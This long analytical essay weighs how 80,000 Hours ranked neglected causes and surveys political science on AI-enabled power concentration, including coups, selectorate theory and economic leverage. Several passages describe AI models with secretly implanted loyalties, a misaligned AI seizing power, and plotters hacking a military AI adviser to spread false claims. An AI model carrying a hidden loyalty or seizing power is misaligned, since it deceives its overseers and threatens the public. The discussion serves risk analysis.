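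Hilton (2022), in the 80,000 Hours profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, knew of nobody working on the problem full-time. 80,000 Hours called the area "highly neglected" in the profile, although it thought the risk much lower than Caplan did. In March 2024, 80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism among especially neglected problems in *Particularly neglected causes you could work on*, and warned that such problems might be "full of dead ends" because they had no developed field.

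*Stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) replaced Hilton's short profile with a much longer one. Clare wrote that 80,000 Hours still knew of nobody working directly on the problem. He estimated that think tanks and research institutes spent between $10 million and $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions, work that helps indirectly with the problem. The estimate leaves out most government aid for democracy.

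Clare then considered a much broader definition of existing work on the problem. A totalitarian superpower would threaten every other country, so perhaps some of the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO members spent on their armed forces in 2023 should count as work against that threat. If even a small fraction of that money were effective, one more person working on the problem would add much less. Clare was inclined to reject this definition because the routes he feared most, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and lasting control, were "not on the radar of basically any of the institutions mentioned".

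80,000 Hours discounted most pandemic spending for the same reason, that people in the broad field were preparing for more ordinary disasters. So by 2024 it had narrowed a political problem in the same way as a biological one.

There is another reason to leave NATO's budget out of the count. Clare estimated the risk over the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent control possible
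- a 25% chance that somebody tries to use it for that purpose
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

The product is about 0.3%. He says the last number is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. His estimate of the problem's scale is already lower because of the armies that would resist, so their budgets shouldn't be counted again as a sign that the problem is crowded.

Clare's estimate is close to Caplan's, though they reason differently. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years comes to about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Neither estimate is based on data, and Clare calls his own highly simplified.

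Both profiles rated stable totalitarianism "Sometimes recommended", below nuclear weapons and great-power war. Clare's two reasons were that it would take several unlikely steps and that he knew of few good ways to work on it; he did not cite crowdedness as a reason.

### The judgements side by side

The table sets out how advisers measured each problem and what they concluded. The dates are those of the main documents.

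| Problem | Broad field | Narrower problem | Measure of neglectedness | Judgement and main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics (2014, 2016) | About $130 billion a year | Engineered and worst-case pandemics | $1–10 billion after weighting for relevance | Top three: severe, unusually solvable, neglected |
| Cybersecurity (2019) | About 2.8 million workers | Securing AI and biotechnology against catastrophe | No count; difficulty in hiring | Career worth training for: demand would exceed supply |
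| Nuclear weapons (current profile) | Large government programmes | Largest wars; work that governments don't fund | $1 billion after adjustment; $30 million from philanthropy | "Recommended": plausible war, low existential risk |
| Climate change (current ranking) | About $1.6 trillion a year | None | Whole field, or $6–10 billion from philanthropy | Last core problem: crowded, unlikely to end civilisation |
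| Great-power war (2022, 2023) | About 260,000 people in the US | Preventing the worst wars | 13,000 people, using a 5% share | "Recommended": large but crowded and hard |
| Stable totalitarianism (2022, 2024) | Democracy aid; possibly NATO's $1.2 trillion | Permanent totalitarian rule | No full-time workers; $10–100 million of related work | "Sometimes recommended": unlikely and hard |
| AI-enabled power concentration (2025) | Political science, law and civil society | Control by a few people through advanced AI | A few dozen specialists | Second core problem: severe, very few specialists |

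80,000 Hours didn't count every problem the same way. It weighted the broad field for pandemics, nuclear weapons and war, used the whole field for climate change, and counted only specialists for AI-enabled power concentration. Counting only specialists makes a problem look the most neglected, and 80,000 Hours did this for a political problem. If it had counted pandemics the same way, it would have used the figure of under $100 million, which is at most a tenth of Lewis's estimate.

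These differences don't support the charge that it looked for narrow problems only in technical fields, but they count against the popular argument that political power was too crowded because so many people study it. Someone who rejects work on power for that reason should also reject work on engineered pandemics because of the $130 billion, unless they can show that more of the general work on power carries over to the narrower problem.

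### What could justify the different rankings

A higher chance of extinction would be a good reason to put a problem that many people work on ahead of one that few do. This explains why AI came first, given Hilton's estimate of about a 10% chance of extinction from AI. It also explains most of the case against prioritizing climate change, and it fits the lower priority Karnofsky gave to inequality in 2016.

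It doesn't clearly explain why pandemics came so far ahead of stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours cites a forecasting tournament in which experienced forecasters typically put the chance of human extinction from a biological disaster by 2100 at 1 in 50,000, and subject experts typically put it at 1 in 100. Clare's estimate for totalitarianism, about 1 in 330, falls between the two. But a pandemic can be catastrophic without ending humanity. The same groups gave a 1% to 3% chance of a biological event that kills at least a tenth of the population by 2100. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to work on pandemics, whatever the chance of extinction.

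The ranking of nuclear weapons above stable totalitarianism is harder to justify. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%, a thirtieth of Clare's figure for totalitarianism. It also reports that adjusted spending on nuclear security is at least ten times Clare's upper estimate for work related to totalitarianism. If the two problems were equally tractable and returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar spent on totalitarianism would do about 300 times (30 × 10) as much good as one spent on nuclear security.

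One could close this gap by counting $30 billion of military spending, only 2.5% of NATO's total, as work against totalitarianism, or by giving more weight to the billions of people who might die in a nuclear war that humanity survived. One could also doubt the inputs, since other estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war go as high as 1%. Perhaps nobody at 80,000 Hours made this comparison. Each profile has its own rough estimates, which may not have been meant to be consistent with those in other profiles.

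Tractability is the best-documented reason for the difference. 80,000 Hours calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem and describes specific solutions. Laboratories could regularly sequence the genetic material in waste water to look for anything growing exponentially, governments could stockpile better masks, and building owners could install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Clare had no comparable solutions for totalitarianism. He noted that wars, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators had brought down past regimes, but that few of his readers could safely influence any of these. His suggestions included AI governance and defensive technology, though he admitted that the list of promising technologies was short.

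Those lists got longer once people studied the political problem in more detail. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile based largely on the 2025 coups report, proposes monitoring how AI companies use their own models, inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties, and requiring several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme action. These are specific tasks that an engineer or a lawyer could start on. Earlier profiles may have lacked them because the problem was hard, or only because few people had looked for them.

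In October 2024, 80,000 Hours rated permanent totalitarian rule "Sometimes recommended". A year later it had a profile of extreme power concentration, which now stands second on its list. The two problems aren't identical, since a few executives could control the world without setting up a totalitarian state. But political science hadn't shrunk in the meantime, so crowding in the broad field can't explain the higher ranking. More plausible causes are that AI had advanced quickly and that Davidson and his colleagues had described in detail how a small group could use AI to take power.

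Late attention therefore explains the documents better than a double standard does. 80,000 Hours was writing about pandemics in 2014 and recommended work on AI risk in 2016, but didn't profile stable totalitarianism until 2022, when it immediately judged the problem neglected. Before then, nobody there seems to have estimated what share of political work was relevant to the problem and concluded that the share was too high for the problem to count as neglected. A critic can still object to the delay, because a problem that nobody assesses gets no recommendation, however neglected it is.

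Applying Lewis's later discount for pandemics to political power in 2017 would have left between 0.8% and 8% of 100,000 people, or about 800 to 8,000. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI risk, so misalignment would still have been less crowded by a factor of at least 8 and perhaps more than 80. But on Lewis's figures, worst-case pandemics received 20 to 200 times as much money as AI risk in 2020, and 80,000 Hours still recommended work on them. By that standard, it could also have recommended work on AI-enabled power concentration while ranking it below misalignment.

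## What political science and law had and had not modelled

Political scientists and lawyers had worked out a great deal about how rulers gain and keep power without AI. But nearly all of that work starts from the fact that a ruler needs other people, and advanced AI could make this less true. If they had already worked out how a small group could use AI to take power, the relevant share of their work would have been high, and newcomers could reasonably have left the problem to them.

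The idea that rulers need cooperation is old. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but still had to win over his own guards. Modern scholars differ mainly in whose cooperation they study: political supporters, soldiers, taxpayers or officials.

### The ruler's supporters

Selectorate theory formally models how many supporters a ruler needs and how much the ruler must spend to keep them. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers, S and W. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition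 is often about half of those who vote. In a one-party state, the winning coalition might be a few dozen generals and officials.

Leaders can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the coalition. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If her coalition has 10 members, she can instead give each of them up to $100, and they prefer the money. If it has 100 members, she can give each only $10, and they prefer the public good. At 50 members, each share is $20, so the two options are worth the same to them.

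To find out how much of the budget the leader can keep, one needs a rival. In *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, a challenger tries to win over the leader's supporters. He can't commit to including any of them in his own coalition, so each has only a W/S chance of a place. Let R be the budget and p the price of a public good worth one unit to every citizen. If p is less than S, the challenger's best offer to each supporter is worth

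(R − p)/S + 1.

The leader has to match this offer for every member of her coalition and can keep the rest. If R is 2,000, S is 1,000 and p is 200, the offer is worth 2.8 units, and the slides' formulas give these results as the coalition shrinks:

| Size of coalition | Leader spends | Leader keeps | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,100 | 900 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 280 | 1,720 | 2.8 | 0 |
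| 10 | 28 | 1,972 | 2.8 | 0 |

When the coalition shrinks, the remaining supporters gain nothing, because the challenger's offer doesn't depend on the coalition's size, W. The leader keeps the saving. Once the coalition has fewer than 200 members, she also stops paying for the public good, because it costs more than it is worth to them.

A larger selectorate helps the leader as well. More people then compete for the challenger's favours, so a supporter who changes sides is less likely to get any. (The slides' closing summary has leaders keeping less as the selectorate grows, but the formulas imply that they keep more.)

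AI systems that did the coalition's work would reduce W, and the table suggests who would lose. But the model can't describe a ruler with no coalition. In the model, a challenger wins by luring supporters away, so a leader with no supporters to lose would rule forever. In practice, people would probably struggle over something else, such as who can change the army AI's instructions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that every member of the selectorate carries equal weight, but an engineer who could change those instructions might matter more than all the generals.

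The evidence is another reason for caution. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised some of the statistical tests behind the theory. The theorists accepted a criticism of their method but maintained that the size of the coalition predicts what governments provide. Even if they are right, every ruler in the data depended on other people, so applying the theory to a ruler who doesn't means extrapolating.

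### Soldiers who wait to see who wins

*Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on selectorate theory, treats coup plotters as one kind of rival. In this theory, the leader must give supporters just enough to keep them from defecting. This explains why someone might join a plot, but not how plotters win when most of the army has not joined them. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions.

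Naunihal Singh offered an explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), which Davidson summarises in the AXRP podcast interview *46*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, so in a crisis they try to be on the winning side, which means guessing what the others will do. Before a coup, even soldiers who dislike the government obey it because they expect everyone else to.

Plotters have to change that expectation. They might seize the radio station and announce that senior generals support them. They might call the commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone there has agreed, and wait for someone to object. If a tenth of the army occupies the main buildings and nobody broadcasts a denial, the rest may conclude that the coup has succeeded, even if most of them would have liked to stop it.

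People can still resist after a coup. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could weaken this check, since a junta could use it to replace people who wouldn't cooperate.

Singh's account still applies if an army is only partly automated. In one of the scenarios in *AI-enabled coups*, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support. This message serves the same purpose as the radio broadcast in Singh's account, but it is faster and more convincing.

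A fully automated army is different because its machines react as their designers trained them to and don't have to guess who will win. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Someone trying to keep the army out of politics might choose that default.

### Taxpayers and officials

Rulers also need money. A common account of how parliaments gained power is that kings who wanted more tax had to bargain with people who could hide or withhold their wealth. A government with oil has less need to bargain, because it can collect its revenue from a few wells. Political scientists call the resulting harm the resource curse.

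In a review published in 2015, Michael Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods than most earlier research had, and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. There is therefore better evidence that oil keeps dictators in office than that it destroys established democracies.

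Legal limits on rulers depend on officials who refuse unlawful orders. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused a national uproar, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within weeks. In South Korea, a special forces commander testified that President Yoon ordered him in December 2024 to drag legislators out of the National Assembly, and that he did not do it.

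Neither president could do everything himself, and a larger project needs many more people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to convince many people that it is acceptable, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

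Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI replacing people who protect everyone else by refusing to obey. Military robots or AI officials could obey one leader, who would then not need anyone else's agreement. Their report is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts, including at controlling robots that can fully replace soldiers.

A leader might get such an army without anybody setting out to build a disloyal one. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rush to buy AI-controlled robots because a rival power is threatening war. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some robots obey unlawful orders. According to the report, the military AI systems of 2025 followed instructions and left human operators to make sure they acted legally. If armies keep that arrangement and then remove the operators,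 nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order.

Davidson believes it might be entirely legal under current American law to program military robots to obey the president. The framers of the Constitution meant to limit a president's control over the army, but they wrote no rule for an army of machines. Davidson isn't a lawyer, and a court might give more weight to the framers' intention than he expects.

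AI officials could also let a leader use the many legal powers that governments have but rarely use because they lack staff. A tax agency with unlimited AI auditors could examine all of the president's opponents, find real mistakes, and never examine the president's friends.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the organisation that uses it but really serves someone else. Political scientists and economists have long studied agents who conceal what they want, such as corrupt officials and spies. Employers can vet and watch these agents and punish the ones they catch.

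These methods assume that the agents are separate people. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, each with a 1% chance of being secretly disloyal, and a coup needs at least 10 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least 10 are disloyal is less than one in ten million. If the army instead uses 100 copies of one AI model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the probability is 1%. Real conspirators recruit each other, so the figure for human commanders is too low, but they run a risk each time they ask someone to join. Copies of a disloyal model don't need to recruit each other, because they are all disloyal from the start.

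The report also describes how a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of AI systems to the next once they do most of the work of building their successors, and how systems could carry it into an army years later. This danger was still speculative when the report came out in April 2025. Researchers had trained models that concealed their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Giving a prominent system a sophisticated hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult.

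A hidden loyalty closely resembles what alignment researchers fear. In both cases, a system pretends to share its users' goals until it can act on its own. The difference is that somebody chooses a hidden loyalty on purpose, while misalignment arises by accident. Davidson compares the two dangers as a whole in three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
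| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The last step could look almost the same in both columns, since an AI that hacks an army's robots uses the same methods whomever it serves. The middle step calls for different expertise. Machine learning researchers study why a system might acquire the wrong goals, while political scientists and lawyers know more about how a small group gets control of a company or a ministry.

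### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for itself. According to the report, a leading company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert by 2030. A president could restrict access to such systems on security grounds, then use them to plan campaigns, find gaps in the law and attack opponents' computers. Davidson thinks the most obvious use would be working out how to get loyal systems into the army.

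Political scientists and historians know a lot about states with better weapons than their neighbours, but less about private companies that seize the countries they operate in. The East India Company ruled much of India, but it needed an army of more than 200,000 men. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products, and suggests two reasons. The manufacturer would need soldiers, who are trained by the state and committed to the law, and it would have to conspire with its competitors, because armies buy from several suppliers.

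Both protections could disappear if weapons needed no soldiers and one company's AI designed most of them. In one of the report's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has built a huge industrial base run by robots. The chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Today, building a private army would take years and many people, so somebody would notice.

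The report also considers a group that hacks the state's own military AI to take control of it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this now feels closer because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Such a group would need both the ability to hack the military's systems and an army that has already deployed fully autonomous systems widely enough to decide a coup. Mythos is evidence about the hacking ability, but a better hacking model doesn't cause an army to deploy those systems.

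In 2025 Davidson was also less sure about AI's ability to make political plans than about its ability to persuade. He expected planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because developers can check a proof automatically but have to wait to see whether a political plan worked.

### Citizens without economic leverage

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that a government might stop serving its citizens even if nobody stages a coup. They compared AI to oil, saying that governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people's education, health or freedom if they earned their money from AI systems rather than from people's work.

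The change in bargaining power could be large. The US government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. If strikes or unrest halved that revenue, the government would lose over 40% of its budget. If AI companies paid 90% of federal taxes and ordinary people paid 10%, the same disruption would cost it only 5%.

The comparison with oil could understate or overstate the effect of AI. Oil states still need people as soldiers, doctors and engineers, and AI could do those jobs too, so its effect might be much stronger than oil's. But a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend on those companies. In selectorate theory's terms, the companies would join the winning coalition as ordinary workers left it, so the government would still answer to somebody. And if Norway is a good guide, countries that are firmly democratic before the money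 arrives may remain so.

Voters would also keep their votes. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. She imagines small groups within the parties using biased AI systems to choose candidates who suit the technology companies. In her scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. People are fairly happy because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In this imagined example, a country could pass most tests of electoral democracy after its voters had stopped deciding much.

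*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) went further. It argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. If companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments replace officials because AI is faster, people would slowly lose the means to correct the results, even if each decision was sensible and nobody intended to take power. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another, as when companies that profit from automation pay for lobbying and media that favour more of it.

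In Drago and Laine's account, this process makes the owners of AI stronger and everyone else weaker. In Kulveit's, even the owners could lose control, because any who insisted on making decisions personally would fall behind competitors who didn't. That outcome would be closer to misalignment than to power concentration, although no single system has to be misaligned in the usual sense.

### Interference with public understanding

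Besides noticing a concentration of power in time, people who want to resist it need to know that others would join them. Scholars of authoritarian rule have studied this for decades. Timur Kuran showed in the 1990s how a government that most people oppose can survive because each hides their opinion and so misleads the rest. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to protest. In 2017 they estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract people rather than to argue with them.

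AI could do the same work more cheaply and adapt it to each reader. If forced to choose, Hadshar would worry more about powerful people who set out to concentrate power than about forces that nobody directs. But biased AI advisers, like those in the Apex AI scenario, could mislead people in either case. When Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust such systems, Hadshar replied that they might if the bias were extreme, but that a moderate bias is more dangerous because people would keep using the systems. She thinks the sources that judges and journalists rely on may matter more than those the general public relies on.

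A censor has to hide information from a public that can look elsewhere. But people may not discover that anything is missing if the tools they search with are biased. This is the main difference between the AI route and older propaganda, and it depends on people having few independent systems to compare.

### Who had seen this coming

Several people described parts of the problem long before the 2025 report. The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1970) that nobody can rule by violence alone, since even a tyrant needs people to carry it out. Her one exception was robot soldiers, which she wrote might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pressing a button. That possibility is the report's main concern.

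*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, also warned that a dictator could send robots against his own people without fearing that they would change sides, as human troops sometimes do. But the report was mostly about the laws of war, and much of the later debate on autonomous weapons has been about whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians abroad.

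John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth drew on history in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) to argue that rulers often gave ordinary people political rights because they needed them to fight. If the argument is right, an army of machines would remove one of the reasons elites accepted democracy.

Ben Garfinkel, then at FHI, combined several of these arguments in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). He observed that democracy has been common for only about two centuries, a small part of the history of states, so it might be a passing phase. He thought automation could end it, since people whose work had no value couldn't threaten to strike, and automated police and soldiers wouldn't side with a crowd. The essay covers both the economic and military routes, but has no formal model or new data.

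Researchers studying digital repression had better evidence, though about much weaker technology. Steven Feldstein found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries, including many democracies, were using AI for surveillance. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) argues that a ruler who can't tell his opponents from everyone else has to keep many people content, but if surveillance lets him identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. Xu found that digital surveillance in China was followed by more arrests of activists, more spending on public security and fewer public goods. The fall in public goods resembles what happens in the selectorate example when the coalition shrinks.

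The most detailed study of AI itself is *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. The researchers then used the weather to estimate whether the technology reduced unrest, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

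Firms that won a contract for facial recognition also produced about 49% more software products over the next two years than before, including products for private customers. Autocracy and AI innovation could therefore support each other, contrary to the hope that dictatorships would stifle the technology. The study is strong evidence that today's AI helps an existing autocracy control protest. It provides little evidence about AI-enabled coups in democracies, because Chinese police officers still had to make the arrests.

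### Replies from political scientists and lawyers

Davidson and his co-authors thank Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi, who have studied coups, and Robert Kaufman, who has studied how democracies decline, for their comments and criticisms on the 2025 report before its publication. The authors say the views are their own, so the specialists' comments don't show that they agreed with the argument.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), De Bruin found that coups are more likely to fail when rulers balance the army with separate armed forces, because plotters find it harder to coordinate. But creating a new force can also provoke officers into attempting a coup. Her findings might carry over to an army divided among several AI systems, as long as the systems were independent of each other. Two AI models trained by the same company would be less of a check on each other than two human forces.

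In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace questioned how much AI helps dictators. People who fear a dictator don't tell him the truth, and an AI system that learns from what they say may repeat his mistakes back to him. This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler with powerful AI would always outwit everyone else. It gives less reason to expect his rule to end soon, since a badly informed ruler with a loyal robot army can make terrible decisions and stay in power.

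Historical evidence also supports some scepticism. The report acknowledges that military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It argues that these countries have been safe largely because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so the record tells us less about an army without soldiers. Davidson thinks executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his own power, are a more immediate danger. He gives Hungary as an example of such a decline and Venezuela as one that went all the way to authoritarian rule.

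Among lawyers, the most direct response is *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors. They point out that a human official who carries out a criminal order can go to prison, whereas an AI system has no legal duties and no fear of punishment. They argue that AI systems in government should refuse to break important laws, as a conscientious official would, and that the law should give AI systems duties even if it gives them no rights.

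Davidson and his co-authors recommend something similar, but they also find a problem that lawyers seldom have to consider. A court usually decides what an unclear law means. If every AI soldier followed a court's rulings without question, the judges could stage a coup by ruling that they held all the power. Today the army would ignore such a ruling. So even a supreme court's authority has an unwritten limit, because people will stop obeying judges who make absurd claims.

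### Old variables and new mechanisms

The routes differ in how much existing theory covers them. The table gives a judgement for each.

| Route | Earlier theory or evidence | What advanced AI changes | How new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal soldiers and officials | Selectorate theory; coup research; duty to refuse unlawful orders | The number of people a ruler needs falls towards zero | Known variable at an extreme |
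| Hidden loyalties | Research on spies and dishonest agents | One concealed aim in every copy, possibly passed to later systems | Mostly new |
| Exclusive access | History of military advantage | A company or a few officials could hold it, and build it secretly | Partly new |
| Loss of economic leverage | Taxation and representation; resource curse | People's work loses value across the whole economy | Known variable at an extreme |
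| Interference with understanding | Research on censorship, propaganda and hidden opinions | The tools for checking information may be biased too | Mostly known |
| Gradual loss of control with no plotter | Scattered work on institutions that drift from their purpose | Institutions no longer need people to take part | Mostly new |

Although the variables were known, scholars had not solved the problem, because a model that works for a variable's usual values may not work at extreme ones. Selectorate theory gives no sensible answer when W is zero, and Singh's account of soldiers' expectations doesn't apply to machines that have none. In both cases, though, a researcher can see which assumption fails and start from there.

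Hidden loyalties are the hardest route to study with political science alone. The best existing models treat disloyalty as a trait of individuals who decide whether to take a risk. To adapt them to AI, a researcher would need to know how similar two copies of an AI model are, whether training removes a concealed aim, and what an inspector can see inside the system. Machine learning researchers are better placed to answer those questions.

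These judgements make the relevant share higher for some routes than for others. Specialists already knew that governments respond to the people who fund them and that coups depend on what soldiers expect. But before 2025, the question of what follows when machines do the work came up mostly in a sentence by Arendt, a passage in a report on weapons and an essay by Garfinkel. Political scientists had therefore not covered AI-enabled power concentration, though they were closer to having the ideas they needed to do so.

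A political scientist in 2016 could have started studying the concentration of power without access to an AI company. She could have used the selectorate model to ask what happens to everyone else as the ruler's coalition shrinks to a handful of people, and looked for the point at which the ruler can ignore a general strike. Hidden loyalties would have been much harder to start studying then, because no AI system was capable enough to have them.

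## Whether the problem was neglected because it is hard

Hardly anyone started working on AI-enabled power concentration. Critics of the early focus on misalignment treat this as an opportunity, but a field can also be empty because capable people considered it and saw no way to make progress. Few engineers work on perpetual motion machines, for example, and that is not a reason to take them up. If power concentration attracted few people because it is very hard to prevent, the small number working on it is not a reason to join them.

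### When low numbers are a warning

Effective altruists have a simple model of this. Let N be the proportional boost that one newcomer gives to the effort on a problem, which is 1/R when R people already work on it. Let P be the newcomer's estimate of the problem's scale multiplied by its tractability. Let u be the correction the newcomer would make to P after learning everything that other people know. The newcomer's expected marginal impact is then

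N × (P + E[u | N]),

where E[u | N] is the average correction among equally crowded problems. If other people choose problems at random, the average correction is zero, and the newcomer does more good where fewer people work. But if other people share the newcomer's values and know more, they avoid problems with drawbacks that the newcomer hasn't noticed. The correction then tends to be negative for problems with few workers.

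Suppose two problems look equally large and tractable to a newcomer, but one has 10 workers and the other has 100. If those workers chose at random, the newcomer would do ten times as much good by joining the less crowded problem. If they knew something the newcomer doesn't, and progress on the more crowded problem is three times as valuable, the advantage falls to 10/3, or about 3.3 times. If it is ten times as valuable, the advantage disappears.

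The advantage of working on a neglected problem disappears if everyone is fully informed and has the same values, because people keep moving to the best problem until an extra worker does equal good on all of them. A problem with no workers is then worse than the rest, since somebody would otherwise have joined it.

Few people think every neglected problem is neglected because it is hard, and practitioners reply that they ask why a problem is neglected before they recommend it. Analysts can profit from finding an underpriced share, so many of them study a cheap one before deciding not to buy it. Finding an overlooked way to do good brings no such profit, so an unfunded problem may be one that no funder has examined.

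Most political scientists in 2016 had probably never considered what happens when machines replace soldiers, so their absence from the subject is weak evidence that it is hard. The judgements of people who knew about AI and shared effective altruists' values are better evidence for the early priorities. Clare studied stable totalitarianism at length and found few good ways to work on it. Karnofsky feared that paying people to discuss misuse could bring harmful regulation. Critch remembered influential rationalists keeping quiet about who would control AI because they didn't want to start a race. These were all judgements about tractability, so they carry real weight in the model.

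They may also be out of date. Critch later decided that silence no longer prevented anything, and Clare was writing before Davidson and his co-authors proposed specific safeguards. The same reasoning counts against misalignment. In 2015, thousands of machine learning researchers knew more about AI than most effective altruists did, and very few worked on misalignment. Anyone who treats the absence of political scientists as a warning, but not the absence of those researchers, has to explain why.

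### When later workers achieve more

The neglectedness rule also assumes diminishing returns, and its defenders have evidence for this. In many fields, each doubling of performance takes more researchers than the one before. Lobbyists seem to have more influence on issues that get little public attention. Very cheap opportunities must also run out. A charity that saves a life for $100 couldn't spend $1 trillion at that rate, because it would have to save 10 billion people, which is more than are alive.

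Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips by then had roughly a million times as many transistors, so each researcher was adding over 50,000 times as many per year. Returns per researcher therefore fell if progress is measured in doublings, but rose if it is measured in transistors added. The lobbying evidence compares different issues, so it doesn't show that the second lobbyist on an issue achieves less than the first.

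In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), the philosopher Antonin Broi used this kind of doubt to improve an old criticism of effective altruism. Critics had complained that effective altruists neglect large institutions and, as Lisa Herzog wrote in 2016, take the existing order as given. The usual answer is that effective altruists would try to change institutions if that did the most good. Broi accepts that their principles allow this, but suggests that critics look instead at the movement's methods, especially its assumption that returns diminish and its habit of taking the easiest opportunities first.

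Broi calls an intervention systemic if its marginal returns increase over some large range of resources. He illustrates the difficulty with two donors, Alice and Bob, who can each fund either easy projects or one systemic change:

| | Bob funds the systemic change | Bob funds easy projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the systemic change | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice funds easy projects | 0.6 | 1 |

The systemic change needs more money than one donor has, so if only one of the two donors funds it, only the easy projects achieve anything. If both fund easy projects, the total is 1, and either donor would lower it to 0.6 by switching to the systemic change alone. They reach 2 only if they both see the larger opportunity and agree to fund it together. A donor who always funds the best remaining small project has no reason to look for such an opportunity or save up for it.

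Broi doesn't claim that any particular systemic intervention is worth funding. He also concedes that campaigning for a law can have diminishing expected returns. The law either passes or fails, so the actual returns jump when there is just enough campaigning, but campaigners seldom know how much that is.

For example, suppose a law passes once enough people campaign for it. The table shows how much one more campaigner raises its chance of passing, depending on what campaigners know about the number required.

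| Number of campaigners required | Fifth campaigner adds | Hundredth campaigner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0 | 100 percentage points |
| 81 to 120, all equally likely | 0 | 2.5 points |
| 1 to 200, all equally likely | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 to 200, every doubling equally likely | about 3.8 points | about 0.2 points |

In the first two rows, someone should join a campaign that already has 99 people rather than one with four. In the last row, the logarithmic case, the fifth campaigner does about 20 times as much good as the hundredth. The neglectedness rule is therefore safest when people know little about how hard a problem is. When they know that success takes a large effort, the fact that many people are already working on a problem can be a reason to join them.

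The first people to work in a new field also have to define the problem, find colleagues and build tools before they can make much progress. Those who come later can use all of this. A group that spends two years building AI models with known hidden loyalties saves every later group of auditors most of that time, so the tenth group might achieve more in a year than the first did. This is a reason to be cautious about founding a field, though somebody has to do the early work if anyone is to benefit.

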